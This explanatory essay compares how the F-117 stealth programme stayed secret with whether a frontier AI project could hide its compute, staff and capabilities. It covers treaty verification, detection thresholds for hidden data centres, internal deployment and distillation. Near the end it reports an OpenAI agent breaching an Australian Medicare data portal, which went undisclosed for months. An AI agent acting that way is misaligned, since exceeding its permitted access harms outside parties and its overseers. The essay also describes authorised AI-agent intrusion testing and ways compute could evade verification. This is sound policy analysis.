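The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the size of a group changed, its formula applied the latest number of people to the whole period. Robbins points out that the resulting curves sometimes fell, as if a secret could become secret again after exposure. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt)

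The original and corrected formulas give the same result when the number of people is constant, so the 5% result stands. They differ when the number grows. If the F-117 workforce had risen steadily from 500 to 2,500 over the five years, the original formula would still give 5%, but the corrected one would give 3%.

Even after the correction, the formula gives an unlimited number of people a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Multiplying together the chances of keeping the secret in each year would avoid this. It would barely change the 5% figure but would raise the 90% in the table to 95%.

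### What the model leaves out

The stealth fighter had been combat-ready for 34 months when The Washington Post reported that it was. The model puts the chance of exposure by then at about 3% with the lowest leak rate and about 73% with the FBI rate. The FBI rate fits better, although a single case cannot establish the true rate.

The comparison also depends on what counts as exposure. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a philosophical analysis of such arguments, treats a secret as exposed only once a reputable news source has affirmed it. By that test, the F-117's existence was exposed in 1986 at the latest. The remaining secrets still had value, contrary to Grimes's assumption that one leak makes a secret worthless. A Soviet planner who believed the Post still did not know the aircraft's shape or radar cross section.

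In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) similarly argues that a plan may need to stay hidden only until it has achieved its purpose, and that the public often fails to believe a true leak. He also doubts that Grimes's three scandals have enough in common to provide a typical rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, had published their work in medical journals.

All three scandals also involved conduct that a decent employee might feel obliged to report. F-117 crews mostly thought they were protecting a legitimate weapon, so they were probably less likely to talk than the people in Grimes's cases. Officials arguing over budgets or credit had other reasons to talk.

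A larger gap is that Grimes deliberately counts only leaks from insiders, which leaves out crashes. The risk of a crash depends on how many hours pilots fly, in what conditions and over whose land. Halving the number of people who knew about the F-117 would not have made Mulhare any less likely to crash near Bakersfield. Two pilots died in F-117 crashes between October 1983 and November 1988, or about 0.4 fatal crashes a year. That is about 40 times the yearly leak rate in the 5% calculation, although not every crash reveals a secret.

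The risk of being photographed depends on how often an object is outdoors and who can get near it, as Aviation Week's telephoto picture showed. Budgets become harder to hide as spending grows, because legislators and auditors have to approve or check more of it. A formula that contains only people, time and a leak rate leaves out these risks.

Leaks are also independent in the model, but in practice one disclosure often leads to another. The Post's article may have resulted partly from the Bakersfield crash, so it is not a reliable measure of how often insiders talk unprompted.

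### The secrets nobody can count

Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, because nobody can list the ones still being kept. Hagen sees this as a basic weakness in any claim that large secrets tend to come out. Grimes accepts that it may have made his leak rates too high, but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate.

Counting only the secrets that came out can greatly overstate the rate of exposure. Suppose ten similar secrets began 20 years ago. Three came out after ten years each, and the other seven are still secret. A researcher who knew only about those three would divide three exposures by 30 years of secrecy and get 0.1 exposures a year. Including the other seven adds 140 years without an exposure, which lowers the rate to 3/170, or about 0.018. The researcher's estimate would be nearly six times too high.

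Grimes counted whole institutions as knowing a secret, which pushes his result in the other direction. If that count is too high, his estimate of how likely each person was to talk is too low. Nobody knows which error is larger, so his "best case" is not a dependable lower limit.

Secrets that governments later reveal by choice provide a little more evidence of how well groups keep secrets. If 10,000 codebreakers had leaked at the FBI rate after 1945, they would have had essentially no chance of keeping their secret until 1974. At the lowest rate, their chance would have been about 31%, or somewhat higher allowing for deaths. Their record suggests that large groups can sometimes be far more discreet than the FBI case would suggest. It isn't perfect, though, because John Cairncross passed decrypted messages from Bletchley Park to the Soviet Union during the war.

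Governments also choose which secrets to release, and they may prefer successful projects or technology that no longer matters. The comparisons with the F-117 have the same limitation. They can show that a condition was unnecessary in one case, but they cannot show how often programmes that meet every condition succeed, because the most successful ones are still secret. The public learned of the United States' stealth helicopter only because one crashed during the bin Laden raid and left its tail behind.

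## Could an AI project hide its staff, buildings and computing?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train them for months on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city, and need more chips to run the finished models. The industry calls this processing power "compute". Of the conditions that kept the F-117 hidden, limited visibility is the hardest for a project this large to meet.

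### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, publishes estimates for 99 AI data centres. It expresses compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. At the end of November 2026 these five sites had the most power for computing equipment:

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing equipment | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
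|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Cooling and other overheads bring the capacity of all 99 sites to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

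Tonopah was small by comparison. About 2,500 people worked there, and military construction for the F-117 programme cost $295 million. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the capital cost of one Nebraska data centre, with less than a fifth of Colossus 2's power, at $9.0 billion. If prices have tripled since the 1980s, that is about ten times the F-117 construction cost, though it presumably includes the chips. Tonopah was also surrounded by a closed test range, whereas Colossus 2 is in a large city.

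The chips can be traced before they reach any building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips have many buyers, as did the F/A-18 engines that Lockheed used, but an order for 100,000 chips is hard to mistake for routine business. They would fill 3,125 cabinets at 32 chips each, the standard layout in a model described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

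Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Analysts can measure the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, estimate how much heat it can remove, and work back to the site's electrical power. They then estimate the compute from that power and the type of chip they think is inside. Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. 404 Media reports that for one Meta site, Epoch AI combined land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, because Meta had spread its chips among tents, shared facilities and ordinary buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent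 check, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone.

Converting power into compute adds uncertainty. By the table's figures, an H100-equivalent uses about 0.8 kW at Colossus 2 and 1.3 kW at New Carlisle, because some chips do more work per watt than others. An analyst who knew only a site's power could therefore misjudge its compute by half. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's compute to grow four and a half times by 2028 while its power rises by only two thirds.

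Forecasts can also be wrong. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reported in January that Epoch AI expected Prometheus to exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. The November figure of 676 MW, plus the 20% to 50% that Epoch AI allows for overheads, gives 811 to 1,014 MW. Whatever the reason for the gap, this is considerably less than the forecast.

Planning records give neighbours an early warning, though often a vague one. Permits and council agendas use ordinary terms such as "light industrial" long before anyone publicly identifies a data centre, according to a report by Erin Brockovich and Suzanne Boothby described in Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data*. The unit that built Tonopah was just as vague when it described its purpose as supporting "new activities". Such wording delays recognition of a data centre by months rather than years. A utility still has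 to plan for the extra demand, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Capacity is visible, purpose is not

The size of a data centre reveals little about what its owner does there. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative". A company can use the same chips to run experiments, train a model or answer customers' questions. It can also change a building's use. GlobeSt reports that Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and that Meta converted it to frontier AI work in early 2025.

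A foreign intelligence service could count every chip in a building and still not know whether the company was training a new model there. Soviet analysts had the same difficulty with the closed hangars at Tonopah. An AI company's paying customers are a better cover than the A-7s were, because they are real and numerous.

Business partners are better placed to know. Amazon and Oracle own the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use at New Carlisle and Abilene, so a second company has records of each project. This also applies abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Veld and Baker examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Their initial estimate, based on public data, is that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. An operator would normally know who its customer was and how many chips the customer rented, but not necessarily what the customer's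 model could do.

Finding out what happens inside a known site requires access to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check compliance with an AI agreement. They separate the compute that a state declares from the compute that it does not. For declared compute, one of their methods works like an audit:

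1. The state reports what its chips have done.
2. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. Power meters and other sensors give an independent estimate of how much work the chips did in total.
4. Inspectors compare the total with the report. If the declared work explains only 80% of it, the state has to account for the other 20%.

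Inspectors could also use security features built into the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement, which fits the experience at Tonopah.

### Looking for a site that nobody has declared

A state that wanted to break an agreement might use a data centre that inspectors did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared how eight proposals would find one. Two of the most detailed proposals, by Harack and colleagues (2025) and by Baker and colleagues, rely on satellites, aircraft, whistleblowers and other human sources. Harack and colleagues would also monitor power consumption, and Baker and colleagues would also use electronic and signals intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)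 lists 28 mechanisms for policing research as well as hardware, including a group aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal expert assessment of their costs and benefits, not by a record of how well each one works.

Public information has been enough to trace most AI chips to an owner, but few to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them, but had located the buildings for only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. A determined search would find more than 15%, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

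The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and the two governments could trace others through Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records. This estimate assumes that governments can compel companies to hand over their records, which Epoch cannot do. Even so, the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. They would matter most if one owner had gathered them, since thousands of owners with a few dozen chips each could not easily train a frontier model.

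Unusual locations do not seem to make computing much easier to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to hide compute, and that they are most visible during construction and maintenance.

The size of a data centre matters more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 estimate by Clymer that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, 13 times that threshold. They also cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 MW, so inspectors would have to rule out hundreds of ordinary sites even among those that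 satellites can reliably detect.

### If frontier capabilities need less compute

The case that large projects are too exposed to hide depends on their staying large. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If it continues, the power needed for a fixed amount of compute after t years is:

power = 130 MW / 1.6^t

| Years of progress after the H100 | Power for the compute of 100,000 H100s |
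|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW |
| 4 | 20 MW |
| 6 | 8 MW |

The power requirement falls below 10 MW after about five and a half years. Better training methods would shorten that time, because a developer could reach the same capability with fewer calculations.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before any other part of an AI agreement, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, there are more buildings to check, and fewer people work in each. Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their findings offer little reassurance about smaller projects.

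How much this matters depends on the hidden project's goal. Leading developers have used better chips to build more powerful models, not to shrink their data centres, and Colossus 2 already has nearly 15 times the compute in the example. A government trying to secretly build the best model in the world would have to keep up with them, so its project would remain conspicuous. If it wanted only to match what the best models can do today, it would need a smaller site every year. Stealth aircraft never became easier to hide in this way, because a bomber has to be big enough to carry its bombs.

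Koopmanschap and Barten's approach relies on tracking every new chip from the factory. They argue that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. With such tracking, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. The study considers only technical feasibility, not political or commercial resistance. It also excludes ordinary graphics cards and processors, and leaves open whether someone could misuse those instead.

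All these proposals assume an agreement under which states accept inspectors and share records. Without one, a government that suspected a secret project would have to rely on its own intelligence services, public information and people willing to talk.

### Employees and intruders

Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. States could use these sooner than the technical methods because they need no new technology. But they work less well if only a few loyal people know the secret, which is the situation that careful recruitment at Tonopah aimed to create.

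Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring where AI researchers work. Only one of the other seven proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes this. AI researchers often publish papers, speak at conferences and move openly between rival companies. If several well-known researchers stopped doing so at once, outsiders might ask why, as Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 after American physicists stopped publishing on fission. This would be a weak clue on its own, because companies also keep commercial research private.

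AI companies had a poor record with secrets in 2026. In March, a mistake in Anthropic's website software made nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described the model as far more powerful than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it. The leak is limited evidence about how well a company could keep a serious secret, since Anthropic was already preparing to publicise the model. But an outsider learned of a frontier model without spying, through an error unrelated to AI.

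A month later, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos itself, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. According to Tech Brew (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) concluded that if a group on the chat service Discord could get in, China already had.

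The incident at OpenAI in the autumn involved an employee. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a criminal complaint that accuses an engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. Staff found it on 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. The company put a camera in the room, which, according to the FBI, filmed the engineer returning to look behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed source code, customer data or model weights (a model's trained parameters). The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

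Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers and entered through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

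*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement to the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, Anthropic protected its most valuable systems better than the ones its office staff use. But an unnamed Trump administration official concluded that Chinese hackers might soon be able to do what a new company had just done. Like the inference about Discord, this is a reasonable guess about what China could do, but not evidence that China has done it.

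The messages that Cathedral reached could have revealed that a secret model existed, and perhaps what its developers thought of it, even though the weights stayed protected. Reporters' knowledge of the F-117 in 1986 was similarly incomplete.

The theft of a model's weights would do far more damage than the theft of an aircraft's drawings. The drawings are of little use to a rival without the right manufacturing skills, whereas a thief with the weights and enough chips could run the model without repeating its training.

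### Whether a government could do better

A government could recreate several of the conditions that protected the F-117. It could build on closed land, vet every employee, prosecute those who talked and do without customers. It might also produce some of its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could have a secret data centre without a large new grid connection.

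But a government would have to recruit from the existing industry. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on how the United States might run a national programme, found security at leading AI companies far from adequate and warned that a capable adversary could easily steal sensitive work and compromise a national project. The breaches of 2026 support the finding about poor security, but none of them shows a foreign state succeeding in such a theft.

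The report also considers it a risk that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals. Many of them might not qualify under the rules of a special access program, and excluding them would deprive the project of much of the expertise it needed. It would also not remove the risk of spying, since two of the Soviet Union's sources at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York.

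## Could an AI system be used without revealing what it can do?

An F-117 kept most of its military value while it sat in a hangar, because Lockheed built it for a war that might never come. An AI model produces no revenue or research unless someone runs it, and rivals may soon build one as good. The closest equivalent to the F-117 would be a model that a government saved for one surprise cyberattack. Even that model would probably lose value over time, as defenders used newer public models to find and fix the weaknesses it was meant to exploit. For nearly every other purpose, the owner has to run the model to benefit from it, so its secrecy depends on how much each kind of use reveals.

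### Public release, limited release and internal deployment

| Kind of use | Who uses the model | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone who signs up | Most of what it can do, because customers, researchers and rivals all test it |
| Limited release | Partners the developer chooses | What the partners publish or let slip |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | What the company announces, employees leak or an accident exposes |

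A developer cannot control what customers find out about a public model. In November 2026 three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with generating the main ideas.

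Internal deployment is much harder to observe. Stix and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* to start a discussion about how to govern the practice. They acknowledged a significant gap in public information about how companies deploy AI internally, and considered internally deployed systems the least transparent to AI researchers outside the company.

Later writers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. Some restrict it to models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. The paper calls models that outsiders cannot access "unreleased models", whatever the company does with them.

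A company can hide a model, or it can sell the model openly and hide what the company itself does with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A customer with access to the same model could not tell what a company achieves by running thousands of copies together.

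Companies use many models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples, and notes that a company could also use a model internally without ever releasing it.

### Research that leaves few traces

When a public model misbehaves, users complain and the company often responds. Internal use produces no such signals, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). If a company uses a model to speed up its own research, outsiders see a better model some months later, which they could equally attribute to more chips or staff. The results of wartime codebreaking also had other believable explanations.

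The best evidence of how much such use can achieve comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

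METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Many of the tests had clear right answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

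Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz writes that those models were consistent with steady progress apart from one sudden jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

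Some information about the acceleration was already public, though. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. Mowshowitz complains that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was much faster than outsiders thought. As with the 1986 press reports about Tonopah, readers had no easy way to tell how reliable the public information was.

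### What an outside evaluator can publish

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk.

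This resembles what Harold Brown did with stealth in 1980, when he confirmed the overall result and classified the details. The important difference is that METR, an independent group, had examined the details and vouched for the result. Readers still have to trust METR on much of it. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or free use of its unreleased models, and it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

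An evaluator with access can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In its published risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

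Anthropic could defend its sentence because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version left readers with a weaker impression than the company's own staff had. Donald Hicks did something similar in 1986 when he told Congress, accurately, that there was no F-19 programme.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had also relied on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and a staff survey.

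Evaluators gained more access in the autumn. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

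Such access makes it harder for a company to hide a large internal advance from all outsiders. But both companies granted the access voluntarily, so it offers less protection against a company that decides to keep quiet.

### OpenAI published the results and kept the model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use. A month earlier, it had announced the model's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, and the model showed that they can.

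The dates come from OpenAI's announcements, including OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the model |
| 5 September | The model solves the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the solution |
| 21 September | OpenAI states that the model has solved more than 100 long-standing problems |
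| 6 October | OpenAI posts the 722 manuscripts, on 372 problems |

The public learned what the model could do 11 days after its training began, whereas the Air Force flew the F-117 for more than seven years before acknowledging it.

Mathematicians could check the result OpenAI announced in September without having the model, whereas Brown's listeners in 1980 had to take his word that stealth aircraft worked. The two announcements looked alike at first. OpenAI told reporters about its result on a press call, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, objected that rival mathematicians had published proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day as the announcement, provides both a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

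OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes what the company included in the October release. It disclosed much of what the Pentagon had chosen to protect:

| Question | Pentagon, August 1980 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Yes, several vehicles have flown | Yes, here are the results |
| How well? | Secret | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, at an average cost equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
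| Can outsiders check? | No | Yes, with Lean proofs for many of the results |
| How does it work? | Secret | Ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the model |
| When will it be available? | Secret | OpenAI is working on a release, but gives no date |

The figure of 4,000 comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It implies a success rate of about 9%, although some of the 372 results were only partial. OpenAI risked less by publishing such figures than the Pentagon would have, because theorems, unlike stealth aircraft, give no one a reason to develop countermeasures.

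Researchers objected that the model stayed closed. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but not how much people helped the model find the proof or how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI also chose which ability to demonstrate, and the manuscripts do not show what the model could do in other fields, such as finding weaknesses in software.

Publishing so much at once also exposed the model's mistakes. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in the two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

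OpenAI told the public that the results existed, and held most of them back for only a few weeks while it decided how to release them. It consulted AGMAI, an independent group of nine academics that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The group takes no payment from AI companies and publishes its advice to them.

OpenAI had shown results from unreleased models before. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The Decoder reported that OpenAI withheld the technical details and had no plans to release the model for months. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. That August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented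 work by an internal version of its next major model, Astra, at an estimated cost of about $2,000. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Astra was on sale about five weeks later, so the early announcement also advertised a product.

### When a partner makes the announcement

The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) revealed work done with an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running copies of a "non-public Anthropic model", settled a major question about quantum computers in three days. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data cannot do so with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

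A rival could learn from this announcement that the model existed, that at least one outside company had access to it, and that it could contribute to original research. PSI did not name the model. Anthropic did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders could not tell how much of the achievement was due to the model and how much to PSI's own software, so the result gave only a rough idea of the model's ability.

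Anthropic may have been content with the publicity. A developer that wanted to hide a model would need partners with their own reasons to stay quiet, such as intelligence agencies, rather than start-ups, which gain customers and investors by talking about what they have done.

By then, rivals may not have seen one more proof as a sign of a new capability, because several companies were producing such results. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that long-standing problems were being solved so quickly that he could not write about each of them.

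### A rumour was enough for a rival

Soviet engineers could not act quickly on the news that stealth worked, but a rival AI company may already have a model that is good enough and need only a reason to try it on the right problem.

The Navier–Stokes result shows how fast this can happen. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the subject for almost a year when they had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. On 1 September OpenAI staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set their internal model to work on all the open ones. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the model had a solution to Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

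OpenAI also credited a sharp improvement in its model, so it might have tried the problem soon anyway. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout and had put all their drafts into it. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been able to draw on them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked about training. Nothing in these accounts shows that the model learned from the drafts. Still, Lockheed never faced this difficulty, because only someone who uses a rival's AI system for secret work has to give the secret to the rival's computers.

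Hiding a capability also gains little if a competitor already has it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a famous problem about how hard certain calculations are, and OpenAI published its own later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n grid of numbers. Both companies proved that the additions and multiplications needed to compute it grow faster than any fixed power of n:

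- Anthropic's lower limit: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI's lower limit: exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant that may differ between the two results. Anthropic's result is slightly stronger because 4/3 is larger than 5/4. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, but if OpenAI had copied Anthropic's paper, it could have matched the stronger limit, so it probably found its proof separately. It may have had the proof already and published it once there was no longer any point in waiting.

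If either company had kept its model's ability secret that autumn, the other would have lost very little, but governments, the public and developers further behind would not have known that the ability existed.

### Copying a model through its answers

A public release lets rivals copy some of a model's ability as well as observe it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher:

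1. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, x, and saves its answers, y.
2. It calculates how probable the student considers each of those answers, written q(y|x).
3. It adjusts the student to reduce the average value of −log q(y|x).

Using natural logarithms, this value is 4.6 if the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if the probability is 50%. Reducing this value therefore makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would. The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights or know how its owner trained it.

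Distillation needs a large supply of a model's answers, and how many rivals can collect depends on who can use the model. Anyone with an account can question a public model. In a limited release, partners can question the model, but its owner can choose them carefully and monitor their use. If only the developer uses the model, rivals get only what the developer publishes. Several hundred finished proofs are a small training set, and OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning contain less than the reasoning itself.

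On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters wrote in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

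The Chinese reply is right that distillation is common, and the technique is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models, so the reply does not answer the complaint that Chinese companies broke those terms. How much the companies gained is also disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

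A company can limit what it reveals by distilling its best model into a smaller one and selling only the smaller one. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to do this, partly because the largest models are uneconomical to sell. Rivals could then copy the smaller model, but the original would stay inside the company. Customers might not realise that a stronger model existed.

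### Accidents without a crash site

Civilian firefighters reached the F-117 crash site near Bakersfield, but an accident on a computer network may have no witnesses. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

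The breach eventually showed people outside the company that such an agent could get into a government system, but the news came about three months late. After the Bakersfield crash, reporters were asking about a stealth fighter within hours. The Air Force could not control when people saw the fire, whereas a developer may know about a breach before the victim does and can then influence when everyone else finds out.

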